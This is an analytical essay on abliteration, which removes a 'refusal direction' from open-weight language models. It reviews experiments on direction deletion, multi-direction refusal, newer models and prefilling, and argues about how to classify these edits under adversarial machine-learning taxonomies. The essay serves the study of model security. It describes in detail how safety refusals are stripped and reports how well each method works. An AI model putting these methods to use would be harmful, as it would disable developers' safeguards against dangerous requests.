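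Subtracting a constant suppresses refusal about as well as ablation does, but it disturbs harmless prompts more. Their activations contain little of the refusal direction, so subtracting a fixed amount pushes them to values the model does not normally produce. Arditi and colleagues measured how well each version of Llama-3 8B predicted the original model's replies to harmless instructions. The error was 0.195 for the original, 0.213 after ablation and 0.441 after constant subtraction.

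### What the edits did to the models of 2024

Before any edit, the 13 models that Arditi and colleagues tested refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Llama-3 8B, for instance, gave a stock refusal phrase in 95% of its replies. Ablation reduced this to 1%, and the share of replies that a separate safety model classified as safe fell from 97% to 15%.

Those two figures don't cover replies that neither refuse nor do any harm. For example, when asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, an edited Gemma 7B gave a recipe for a bath bomb made with baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt.

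Adding the direction had the opposite effect. Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. Together, the results support the claim that the direction controls refusal rather than merely accompanying it.

Arditi and colleagues then compared weight orthogonalization with jailbreaks on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests with its own judge. HarmBench uses each model's default system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's text. Someone who holds the weights can leave this prompt out, so the researchers measured the attack success rate with and without it.

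| Edited model | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With no attack at all, the rate was 0.0% for Llama-2 7B and 7.0% for Qwen 7B. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, run afresh for each request, reached 34.5% and 79.5%. (The strings it finds can work by suppressing the same direction.)

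Llama-2 seems to follow system prompts more closely than Qwen does, though nobody knows why. Llama-2's system prompt includes an instruction to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. This difference in wording alone does not seem to explain the Llama-2 results, because when Arditi and colleagues gave Llama-2's prompt to the edited Qwen models, the models' success rates hardly changed, at 75.5% for the 7B model and 78.0% for the 14B. They also tried 12 different system prompts on the edited Llama-2 7B, and its success rate varied widely, averaging 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points. The column without the system prompt is the relevant one for an attacker who has the weights.

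Scores on tests of other abilities, excluding TruthfulQA, fell by less than 1% on average, and most of the differences were indistinguishable from noise. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, which fell from 48.1 to 41.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues think this happened because the test's questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to what models refuse. For example, when asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, whereas the edited version offered possible motives.

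A more recent experiment also suggests that the refusal direction has little to do with what a model knows. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two newer models multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking. Removing the direction left the answers they chose essentially unchanged.

### One direction or several

The claim that a single direction mediates refusal has drawn much criticism since 2024. The dispute is partly about how models represent refusal and partly about how many directions an attacker has to delete, and these two questions can have different answers.

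Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion weights. Some kinds concern safety, such as refusing to help with a crime or to write hate speech. Others involve requests that are too vague to answer or that assume the model has a body. The directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. They were therefore different, but much more similar than two random directions in a space with so many dimensions, which would have a similarity close to 0.

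When Joad and colleagues added the directions to the activations, nearly all of them made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, in about the same proportion whichever direction they used. The style of refusal varied. One direction produced reminders that the model is not human, another terse expressions of confusion, and others moral objections or warnings about the law. The close agreement in their main results is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models were refusing nearly everything at the strengths they report, but they describe the same trade-off at lower strengths.

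Deleting the directions gave less uniform results, measured by the share of previously refused harmful prompts that a model then answered. Deleting the direction for any one kind of refusal led Gemma-2-9B to answer at most 14.1% of these prompts. The share ranged from 14.1% to 39.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 0.9% to 73.5% for Qwen-7B. Deleting a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds gave 81.1%, 69.5% and 87.1% respectively. An attacker who wants to remove refusal broadly may therefore need a more varied set of prompts, but not necessarily a more complicated edit.

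It is not clear how these figures fit with another finding from Joad and colleagues, that deleting a safety direction made safety refusals collapse but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% for the kinds unrelated to safety. The same sort of direction did much worse on the mixed pool than that finding would suggest.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested how many directions are needed to steer refusal. They deleted or added one, two, three or five directions at a time. For refusals of harmful requests, using more than one gave no further benefit in either Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-3B. Different ways of computing the single direction produced different directions that worked about equally well.

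They then made the models refuse for another reason, by telling them in the prompt to decline every request. With this instruction, a model will not even explain the difference between nuclear fission and fusion. Even five directions did not reliably control this kind of refusal, and deleting three or more from the Qwen model began to make its replies incoherent.

This may not explain why Llama-2's system prompt protected it. Wang and colleagues found that a single direction was still enough when they combined harmful requests with an instruction to refuse harmful requests, which is closer to the Llama-2 case. But they tested only two small models, neither of them a Llama-2, so the question is still open.

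Glass and colleagues edited the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using full removal for three and a tuned partial removal for two. On average, the share of harmful prompts that the models refused fell from 90% to 6%. Fine-tuning the edited models on a general collection of instructions and answers, of which about 0.1% were refusals, raised it back to 61%. Across all their experiments, which also included an edit for shorter answers, fine-tuning restored an average of only 0.4% of what the edits had removed, so the models had begun to refuse again by some other route.

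So the refusal direction does not seem to be the only way a model could refuse. It may just be the one that ordinary refusal training relies on. Although the case that one direction fully describes refusal is weak, the case that it gives practical control over safety refusals is fairly strong, at least in models of this size, and an attacker needs only that control.

### Newer models

The developer of a popular tool for removing refusals has said that deleting a direction increasingly fails on the latest models. Young tested this claim on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same family. Young edited both models in each pair, then gave them 972 harmful prompts that had not been used to choose the edits. A judge model counted the refusals.

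Young used several direction-based edits. One deletes the plain difference in means. Another removes the part of the direction that harmless prompts share before deleting the rest, to limit the damage. A third deletes up to four directions, found by sorting the harmful prompts into clusters. Young also tested edits found by optimisation, with different results. The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points, averaged over the direction-based edits.

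| Older and newer release | Difference before editing | Difference after direction-based edits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 |
| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 and Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 |

After editing, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 point below to 37 points above those of their predecessors. In both Qwen pairs, the newer model had refused more by about the same margin before editing. The newer Mistral model also refused more before editing, but the edits erased the difference. The Gemma increase came entirely from Young's set of 200 requests for malicious code. On the public test sets, the newer Gemma refused less than the older one after editing.

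Only the OLMo pair shows a clear increase in resistance. Before editing, the two models refused almost equally often, at 83.2% and 84.1%. After the edit that spares the part shared with harmless prompts, the older model refused 3.6% of the time and the newer one 65.0%. Both models use post-normalisation, but correcting for it still left a gap of 57 points. Young cites evidence from a much smaller OLMo model that training on more varied refusals makes it harder to remove refusal using a single direction, but did not check whether that had happened here.

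The results are also noisy. For each edit, Young ran an automated search over 100 versions and kept the one with the fewest refusals among those that stayed close to the original model on harmless prompts. Repeating the search for the smallest pair with a different random seed changed the refusal rate by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. At Young's best estimate of this variation, only the OLMo increase stood out from the noise under both ways Young modelled it.

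Some of the edits failed. Gemma-4-31B refused 89.3% of the prompts before Young deleted the plain difference in means and 90.1% after. The model is still vulnerable to some direct edits, since the version that spares the shared part lowered its refusal rate to 40.4%.

A limited search also understates what a persistent attacker can do. The unedited Qwen3.8-27B refused 89.9% of the prompts, and the best of Young's edited versions refused 14.0%. An abliterated version that someone else had already released online refused 1.4%, and its average score on the ability tests was within a point of the unedited model's.

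## The case for calling the edit causative

After the edit, a model answers requests that it used to refuse, so the learned function has changed. Among the attacks in the Berkeley papers, only causative ones change that function, which gives a quick argument for calling the edit causative. A longer and considerably stronger argument treats the labelled prompts that the attacker uses to find the refusal direction as training data. Both arguments follow from the Berkeley definitions.

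### The argument from the changed function

The quick argument has two premises:

1. An attack is causative if it changes the learned function $f$.
2. The edit changes $f$.

The second premise is hard to dispute. Weight orthogonalization changes $f$, and if $f$ means the mapping from prompts to replies, activation ablation changes it just as much while the ablation is running.

The first premise has some support in the 2010 paper, where Barreno and colleagues write that in the causative game the attacker "also has influence on f". They explain at greater length that an exploratory attacker does not influence the classifier. If every attack must be either causative or exploratory, the edit can therefore be called causative by elimination, but Barreno and colleagues do not argue that the two classes cover every possible attack.

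The bigger problem is that the first premise leaves out half of the definition of a causative attack. It includes the result, a changed $f$, but omits the means, which is influence over training data. Barreno and colleagues in 2006 and 2010 and Huang and colleagues in 2011 all define causative attacks by this influence.

The attacks that the 2010 paper calls "causative" all work through the training data. In one, by Newsome and colleagues, the attacker plants an irrelevant feature in every malicious sample that a virus detector learns from. The detector learns to treat the feature as a necessary part of the virus, so the attacker can evade it by sending viruses without the feature. In another, Chung and Mok attacked a system that writes its own rules for blocking worms. Their machine first acted as if it were infected, so that the system would analyze its traffic, and then sent traffic resembling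 legitimate requests, so that the system would learn to block those requests. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a 2012 paper, uses the term the same way, describing the class as "causative (manipulation of training data)".

Without the reference to data, the class would also become very wide. It would include typing a new score into the spam filter's table, or replacing the filter's file with an empty one. Barreno and colleagues say they found causative attacks on SpamBayes more compelling to study partly because such attacks are "unique to machine learning systems". But an attacker can overwrite stored values in any program with a settings file.

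### The argument from the prompts

The longer argument keeps the reference to data:

1. A learner is any procedure that takes labelled data and returns a function.
2. The edit takes labelled prompts and returns a new function, so it is a learner and the prompts are its training data.
3. The attacker supplies the prompts.
4. An attack that influences learning with control over training data is causative.

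The fourth premise is the short 2010 definition almost word for word, and the third is plainly true. The first comes from the same paper, which allows any method of selecting a function. A common method, the paper says, is to choose the function that minimises a sum of penalties:

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in \Omega} \sum_{(x,y)\in X} \ell\big(y, f(x)\big) + \lambda\rho(f)$$

The loss $\ell$ penalises wrong answers on the training examples, $\rho$ penalises complicated functions, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

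SpamBayes computes its scores from word counts and never computes a gradient. But Barreno and colleagues show that its scores fit the formula, with the logarithm of a probability as the loss, a term for the filter's prior assumptions as $\rho$, and $\lambda = 1$. On their account, a program that only counts is therefore a learner.

The 2024 edit can be recast in the same way. Let $x_i$ be the activation vector for prompt $i$, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the prompt is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Now look for the two vectors $a$ and $b$ that best predict the activations from the labels:

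$$\min_{a,\,b}\ \sum_i \lVert x_i - a - b z_i \rVert^2$$

The best $a$ is the average over the harmless prompts, and the best $b$ is the difference in means. With averages of $(4,5,2)$ and $(1,1,2)$, for instance, $a = (1,1,2)$ and $b = (3,4,0)$. So the refusal direction, before rescaling to length 1, is the coefficient in an ordinary linear regression. The second half of the edit solves a minimisation problem too. Among all matrices that cannot write along $\hat r$, the orthogonalized $W'$ is the one closest to the original:

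$$W' = \arg\min_{M:\ \hat r^\top M = 0} \lVert M - W \rVert^2$$

where the squared size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries.

Arditi and colleagues call their 128-prompt sets the "train" split and their 32-prompt sets the "validation" split, the usual names for data used to fit a model and data used to choose between versions of it. The names are probably just convention, so they are weak evidence for calling the edit causative.

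The second premise is less secure than the others. One objection is that the 2010 paper's learner takes only data as input, whereas the edit also needs an existing model. This objection does not seem serious, because fine-tuning also starts from a finished model, and one can treat the original weights as a fixed part of the procedure.

A more serious difference is how the labels are used. An ordinary learner looks for a function whose outputs match the labels. A spam filter trained on marked messages, for example, gets better at telling spam from legitimate mail. The edit uses its labels to find a direction inside the model that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, then removes it, so the edited model treats the two groups more alike. It may be more natural to say that the attacker learned a direction from the data and then used it to alter a model, in which case only the first step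 is learning. Fine-tuning differs from the edit because its examples include the answers the attacker wants.

The 2010 paper accepts any method of selecting a function, whether or not the function agrees with the labels, and a supporter of the argument could cite this in reply. But typing a 1 over a 3 is also a method of selecting a function. The paper can define $H$ this loosely because it identifies $H$ by who chooses it, which is the defender in both games.

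A causative attacker corrupts data that the defender's procedure will use. The main objection to the argument is that an attacker who edits a downloaded model does so after the developer has run $H$ on data the attacker never touched. The attacker supplies both the new data and the new procedure used for the edit.

The usual questions about causative attacks then lose their point. Barreno and colleagues treat the fraction of the training data that an attacker controls as an important limitation. They cite a theorem by Kearns and Li about learners that aim for an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$. In general, an attacker can prevent such a learner from succeeding by controlling a fraction $\beta$ of its examples, where

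$$\beta \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For an error rate of 5%, that is about 4.8% of the examples. Someone who edits a model controls 100% of the prompts. The paper says of an attacker with that much control that "it is difficult to see how the learner can learn anything useful". With the edit, the attacker is the learner, so the result is very useful to the attacker.

The objection is strong, but it applies equally to fine-tuning a downloaded model, where the attacker also chooses the examples and runs the procedure, and the developer's training data stay clean. By contrast, fine-tuning a hosted model by uploading examples fits the causative game closely, because the provider still chooses $H$. The same file of harmful examples could therefore be used in a textbook causative attack on a hosted model or, with a downloaded model, in an attack that the game does not cover.

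Home fine-tuning is causative only if "training data" means any data that anybody trains on. That reading is consistent with the short definition but too loose for the games. Under it, the edit is causative if it is a kind of training.

### Four tests for training

People usually distinguish the edit from training because it uses no gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which a loss changes as each adjustable number changes. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving all the numbers a little in the direction that reduces it. Training could also be identified by a loss to minimise, dependence on data or a change to stored weights. Each of these criteria, like the use of gradients, gives odd results when used alone.

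Take gradients first. Suppose someone wants the line $y = \beta x$ that best fits the points $(1,2)$, $(2,4)$ and $(3,6)$. A formula gives the answer at once:

$$\beta = \frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2} = \frac{28}{14} = 2$$

Gradient descent from a starting value of 0 might go through 0.56, 0.96 and 1.25 before reaching the same 2. It would be strange to call only this second computation training, since both fit the same line to the same data. A method can also use gradients without training anything. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the automated jailbreak method, uses them to decide which tokens to try, and its output is a prompt.

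The second test, a loss to minimise, handles regression well but has trouble with LEACE, a method for erasing a concept from a model's activations. After LEACE has erased a concept, no linear classifier (one that compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold) can detect it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes LEACE as achieving this with the smallest expected squared change to the activations, among methods that use only a matrix and a constant offset. So there is a stated quantity to minimise, but the solution is a formula:

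$$x' = x - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2}(x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation and $\Sigma$ describes how the activations spread around it. From right to left, the formula rescales the activations so that they spread equally in every direction, uses the projection $P$ to pick out what separates the two groups, undoes the rescaling, and subtracts the result. For a concept with two values, such as harmful and harmless, $P$ picks out at most one direction.

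If the activations already spread equally in every direction, with $\Sigma$ equal to the identity matrix, the formula would reduce to

$$x' = x - \hat r \hat r^\top (x - \mu)$$

This is activation ablation, except that LEACE sets the amount of $\hat r$ to its average instead of zero. With $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and an average activation of $(2.5, 3, 2)$, every vector would end up with 3.9 units of the direction.

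LEACE was derived by minimising a stated loss, and ablation was not. If that difference were decisive, only LEACE would count as training, although the two operations are nearly the same. A loss is also easy to supply afterwards, as the regression above shows. Every function minimises some loss, such as one that is 0 for that function and 1 for all others, so the test is useful only if it is restricted to losses that somebody set out to minimise.

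Dependence on data is a weak test by itself, because the technician who reads a hundred messages before deciding which score to change has also used data. Still, the test excludes some changes, such as rounding a model's weights to save memory. Simple rounding alters nearly every weight without using any examples, and nobody would call it training.

Rounding also shows that changing the stored weights is not enough to make an edit causative, and it may not be necessary either. Weight orthogonalization changes the stored weights and activation ablation does not, yet the two can produce identical replies to every prompt. Even fine-tuning can leave the original weights unchanged if its results are saved in a separate file that the software loads alongside them.

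Perhaps the most workable standard, which combines two of the tests, is that a procedure trains something if it fits adjustable parameters to data by minimising a loss chosen for that purpose. The 2024 edit mostly does not meet this standard, but several of its successors do.

### From a formula to fine-tuning

All of these methods can produce the same kind of change to a weight matrix. Weight orthogonalization adds

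$$\Delta W = -\hat r\,(\hat r^\top W)$$

which is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. The cheapest common form of fine-tuning also adds a product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ has a few columns and $A$ has the same number of rows. That number is the rank of the change. Teterwak, Saenko and colleagues (2024), in *OP-LoRA*, describe such low-rank adapters as a way to fine-tune large models with only a small number of parameters. A square matrix with 2,880 rows has about 8.3 million entries. A change of rank 1 needs only 5,760 numbers, and one of rank 50 needs 288,000.

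The shape of the change therefore does not distinguish editing from fine-tuning. The software that Young used stores every edit as a low-rank adapter while it runs, even the plain deletion of a direction. Editing and fine-tuning differ in how they produce the numbers in $B$ and $A$.

The 2024 method computes the edited weights from average activations and the original weights, and the only step resembling a fit is choosing one direction from a list of candidates.

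Automated search extends that choice. The software in Young's study varies about ten settings, such as which layer's direction to use and how strongly to apply the deletion in each part of the model, and uses the scores of earlier versions to choose what to try next. The search uses no gradients, but it minimises two stated quantities, refusals and drift from the original model, on data that the attacker chose. Most engineers would call this tuning rather than training, but the 2010 paper does not make that distinction. Its example of a defender's choice of $H$ includes a plan for cross-validation, a standard way of choosing settings by testing them on held-out data.

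Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, replaced the averages with gradient descent. They kept the model's weights frozen, started from a random direction and adjusted it to lower three losses. The first falls as removing the direction makes the model more likely to answer harmful prompts. The second falls as adding the direction makes the model more likely to refuse harmless prompts. The third penalises changes to the model's replies to harmless prompts when the direction is removed.

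Wollschläger and colleagues call this a "training procedure", which seems right, but it trains a single vector. The language model changes only when somebody removes that vector from its activations or weights, using the same projection as before. The procedure also needs the openings of harmful answers as targets, and they obtained these by first ablating the ordinary difference in means. So this version uses both gradient-based optimization and examples of harmful answers, neither of which Arditi and colleagues said their method needed.

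Training the direction mainly reduced side effects. Deleting the trained direction was about as effective a jailbreak as deleting the difference in means, but the drop in TruthfulQA scores was 40% smaller on average. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored 61.1 before either deletion, 52.8 after deleting the difference in means, and 56.7 after deleting the trained direction.

Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, now the default in the tool Young used, does not use directions. As Young describes it, the method fits a low-rank change, of rank 50 by default, to one weight matrix at a time. The objective favours changes that make the matrix's outputs on harmful prompts resemble its outputs on harmless ones, and penalises any change to the harmless outputs. The fitting is done with L-BFGS, which, according to gradientcore's software documentation for *optim::LBFGS*, uses a history of past gradients to estimate how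 the loss curves, and so to choose better steps than the gradient alone would give.

Arbitrary-Rank Ablation thus passes all four tests. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, however, it needs no sample answers and doesn't backpropagate a loss from the final text through the whole model, because each fit uses only one matrix's output.

| Procedure | Uses gradients | Minimises a chosen loss or score | Depends on data | Changes stored weights |
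|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression by formula | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, it creates them |
| LEACE | No | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |
| 2024 edit, activation ablation | No | Only to pick a candidate | Yes | No |
| 2024 edit, weight orthogonalization | No | Only to pick a candidate | Yes | Yes |
| Automated search over edit settings | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Direction found by gradient descent, then deleted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the deletion is made in the weights |
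| Arbitrary-Rank Ablation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, or adds a separate file |

"No gradient training" therefore describes the 2024 method well, but not some methods in use in 2026. Young more carefully writes that abliteration needs "no end-to-end gradient training", which is true of Arbitrary-Rank Ablation. But Young also treats fine-tuning as a separate kind of attack because it requires gradient updates, and that distinction is less reliable now that one of the edits in the same study also computes gradients. Brugere and colleagues call abliteration "a single closed-form weight edit", which fits weight orthogonalization but not Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, because the latter has to approach its solution step by step.

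In their proposed defence, Brugere and colleagues use gradient descent to train a low-rank adapter on the attention and MLP output matrices, which Young's edits also target. Their loss depends partly on the model's internal activations and partly on its final replies. This is clearly training. The computation in Arbitrary-Rank Ablation is similar, although its loss depends only on the outputs of each matrix.

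The Berkeley papers count SpamBayes as a learner although it fits each word's score separately, so fitting a language model's matrices separately should count as learning too. The papers therefore give little support for requiring that training use a loss on the model's final output, a requirement that fine-tuning would meet and Arbitrary-Rank Ablation would not.

On the looser reading of "training data", the case for calling Arbitrary-Rank Ablation causative is about as strong as the case for fine-tuning a downloaded copy. The case for the 2024 edit is weaker, though averaging over labelled prompts is fairly similar to counting words in labelled mail to train a spam filter. On the stricter reading, which the formal games support, none of the three is causative when the attacker runs it on a downloaded copy, regardless of how closely the computation resembles training.

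## The case for calling the edit exploratory

Someone who edits a downloaded model never touches the developer's training data, so on the stricter reading the edit is not causative. If every attack must belong to one of the two classes, it has to be exploratory. There is also a more direct argument for that label, based on the 2006 definition:

1. An attack is exploratory if it leaves the training process alone and uses techniques such as "offline analysis" to discover information.
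2. The developer finished training before the attacker downloaded the model, and nothing the attacker does changes that training.
3. The attacker finds the refusal direction by analysing the model's internal state offline.
4. The edit then exploits a weakness that the model already had.

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues wrote that exploratory attacks "attempt to discover information about the state of the learner". The search for the direction fits this wording well, because average activations are information of that kind. They also considered an intrusion detector whose classification function is public, and pointed out that anyone with access to the function can check in advance that an intrusion will get past every detector that uses it. A person who downloads an open-weight model is in a similar position, except that the attacker in their example does not change the function.

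The exploratory class also seems broader in use than its definition suggests. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues included the example of a spammer who puts the victim's address in the "From" line of a mass mailing, so that bounced messages and angry replies flood the victim's inbox. This attack can work without the spammer discovering anything about the filter or the filter making a mistake. They add that almost any denial-of-service attack belongs in the same class, even when the target is not a learning system. This suggests that they would call an attack exploratory simply because it left training alone. That is probably the best support in the Berkeley papers for calling the edit exploratory, although all these attacks work by sending something to the victim's system.

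### A weakness already in the model

In 2010 Barreno and colleagues described exploratory attacks as ones that "exploit existing weaknesses". The refusal direction exists before the attack, and the edit gives the model no new knowledge. Arditi and colleagues present their results as evidence that safety training is brittle.

But the weaknesses in the Berkeley papers are mostly inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, such as the message about a "w4tch". A harmful request in plain words is usually not one of these, because the unedited model refuses it. The edit works because a small change to the model causes a large change in its behaviour. This fragility is a real property of the trained model, and finding it takes some skill, but it does not make the edit exploratory. The two-word spam filter is fragile in the same way, since a technician can let the watch advertisements through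 by changing one digit.

The difference is clearer in the cost of the exploratory game, which is a function $C$ summed over the evaluation data $E$. Let $E$ be the 100 harmful instructions that Arditi and colleagues gave Llama-3 8B, and let $C$ be 1 for each reply without a stock refusal phrase and 0 otherwise. The original model refused 95 times, so the cost was 5. With the direction ablated, it refused once, so the cost was 99. An exploratory attacker can raise the cost only by choosing a different $E$, but the edit raised it on the same 100 instructions by replacing $f$.

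### What the later definitions rule out

Under the 2010 explanation, an exploratory attacker must not influence the learned classifier, and the defender controls $f$ in the exploratory game. Someone who edits a model takes control of $f$, at least in that copy. Huang and colleagues likewise wrote in 2011 that an exploratory attacker "only influences" the evaluation data.

Later work kept this restriction. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) limits exploratory attacks to the data a classifier receives in use, and adds that they "cannot manipulate the learner". The edit could still count as exploratory under this definition if "the learner" means the training procedure, which the edit leaves alone. That argument does not work for *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), which describes exploratory attacks as ones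 that "do not tamper with the targeted model". The 2016 definition covers white-box attackers, who may know all the model's parameters, so it allows an exploratory attacker to read every weight but not to change any.

An attacker who can change the weights has quite different powers from one who can only read them. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues asked whether all exploratory attacks become trivial for an adversary with full knowledge of the system. For language models the answer seems to be no. The Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack needs complete access to the weights to compute the model's gradients. In the HarmBench results that Arditi and colleagues report, it succeeded on only 28.0% to 36.0% of requests to the three Llama-2 models, even with a separate search for each request.

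### Three senses of querying

It may seem that the edit must be exploratory because the attacker has to query the model to find the direction. But "querying" can mean at least three things:

- **Probing** is asking someone else's system for outputs in order to learn how it works. A spammer who cannot read a filter's table might send it test messages and see which ones it blocks.
- **Crafting** is sending an input designed to cause an error, such as the message about a "w4tch".
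- **Running** is making the model compute something, for any purpose and on anyone's machine.

An attacker can probe with ordinary messages. Barreno and colleagues note that an attacker who already knows enough about the training data and the algorithm can also craft an input without probing.

Finding the refusal direction requires running the model, but neither probing nor crafting. Arditi and colleagues first ran each model on 256 ordinary prompts to get the averages. The harmless ones include a request to describe two benefits of going to college. To compare the candidate directions, they did not even need complete replies. They looked at the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that usually begin its refusals, such as "I" for Llama-3, and added them up:

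$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} p_t$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of those tokens and $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$. They then converted the sum to log-odds, $\ln\big(P/(1-P)\big)$, which separates values close to 0 or 1. If deleting a candidate lowers the probability of a refusal from 0.9 to 0.01, for example, the score falls from 2.2 to −4.6.

An exploratory attacker usually has to disguise the message, which can make it less useful. Barreno and colleagues mention that an obfuscated advertisement may generate fewer sales. An attacker who has edited the model avoids this loss because they send the harmful request in plain words.

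Running the model is too broad a criterion to define a class of attack, because fine-tuning also runs the model on every training example, and ordinary users run it whenever they send a prompt.

### Discovery and edit as separate stages

A natural compromise is to call the search for the direction exploratory and the edit something else. The Berkeley papers give this some support. Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2006 that knowing a learner's decision boundary "could simplify other types of attacks". Their definition of an exploratory attack covers someone who only studies a filter at home, so it arguably also covers a researcher who computes the direction without making the edit.

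In practice the two stages overlap. The averages come from an unaltered model, but Arditi and colleagues chose among the candidates by deleting or adding each one and measuring the effect. Much of the search therefore consisted of trial edits. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) edit one layer at a time, at three strengths, which gives 96 versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama model with 32 layers. They count a request as successfully attacked if any of the 96 versions complies, so the attacker finds out which edit works by making all of them.

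The compromise also leaves open what to call the whole attack. Barreno and colleagues call an attack causative even when the attacker also examines $f$ before choosing the final messages. By the same convention, an attack that starts with exploration and ends with an edit should be named after the edit, but the two-stage reading does not provide that name.

### Prefilling as a borderline case

A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first few words of the model's reply, such as "Sure, here is", and lets the model continue. The model often then gives an answer it would otherwise have refused.

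If the input is only the user's message, prefilling isn't an input attack, because the attacker leaves that message alone and writes part of the output. If the input is every token the model reads, prefilled words are crafted input, much like an adversarial suffix but placed later. This wider definition fits how a language model works, since the model computes each new token from all the earlier ones, whoever wrote them.

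*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) presents evidence that prefilled words act much like any other text. In a model without safety training, blocking the early part of the reply from attending to the prefilled words cut the share of harmful continuations from 64% to 25%. Blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. The model had no trained refusals to suppress, so the prefilled words seem to work mainly by making similar text more likely to follow. Prefilling therefore seems to belong with the exploratory attacks, although the attacker must be able to write in the model's turn, which an ordinary chat window does not allow.

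One could also argue that activation ablation is an input attack, since the later layers of a model compute a function of the vectors they receive and ablation gives them unusual ones. However, Huang and colleagues note that a real adversary cannot directly choose a point in a classifier's feature space (the measurements it works with). The adversary has to write an actual email and let the filter convert it, and some points may not correspond to any possible email. Someone who ablates activations can alter the vectors directly, without finding an input that would produce them.

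The wider definition also has no obvious limit. A model's output is a function $F(x, \theta)$ of its tokens $x$ and its weights $\theta$, and the formula doesn't distinguish the input from the model. If an attacker's changes to activations count as inputs, changes to weights could too, and every attack on a finished model would then be exploratory.

### Identical replies from different weights

Activation ablation does not change the stored weights and weight orthogonalization does, yet the two can give identical replies to every prompt. This is the hardest problem for any classification. Whether the two methods belong in the same class depends on what the classes are meant to distinguish.

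If the test is whether the stored weights have changed, activation ablation is exploratory and weight orthogonalization is not. This test follows the 2016 phrase about tampering fairly literally, but it lets an attacker change the class of an attack by doing the same subtraction at a different time. It would also make fine-tuning exploratory whenever the attacker keeps the result in a separate adapter file. In addition, some changes to the weights leave every output the same, such as swapping two units inside an MLP along with the weights leading into and out of them. The 2010 paper defines $f$ as a function from inputs to labels, which suggests that the function matters rather than the stored numbers.

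Sorting by the function the model computes avoids these results. Both edits change the function, so under the 2010 explanation neither is exploratory. The difficulty is deciding where the function begins and ends. Imagine a small program that adds the same adversarial suffix $s$ to every request before passing it to the model. To someone who sees only requests and replies, the program and the model together compute

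$$g(x) = f(x \oplus s)$$

where $\oplus$ means joining two pieces of text. The combined system answers requests that $f$ alone would refuse, so the function from requests to replies has changed, although nobody has touched the model.

Suffix attacks remain exploratory only if $f$ is the function from all the tokens the model reads to its probabilities for the next token. Suffixes and prefilled words then change the input to $f$, while the two direct edits change $f$ itself. This seems a reasonable place to draw the line, but it is still a choice, and there was little need to spell it out in the Berkeley work for a filter that reads a message and labels it.

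A third option is to sort attacks by the access they require. Barreno and colleagues offer some support for this when they write that the influence axis "describes the capability of the attacker". Both direct edits require the ability to write to the model's internals, whereas a suffix or a prefill requires only the ability to supply tokens. The sorting has to be based on the access used to carry out the attack, not all the access the attacker has. Otherwise a person who downloaded a model and typed an ordinary jailbreak into it would be in the same class as someone who rewrote its weights.

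| Attack on a downloaded model | Changes the stored weights | Changes the function from tokens to next-token probabilities | Requires writing to the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | No | No | No |
| Prefilling | No | No | No |
| Activation ablation | No | Yes, while it runs | Yes |
| Weight orthogonalization | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning with a separate adapter file | No | Yes, while the file is loaded | Yes |

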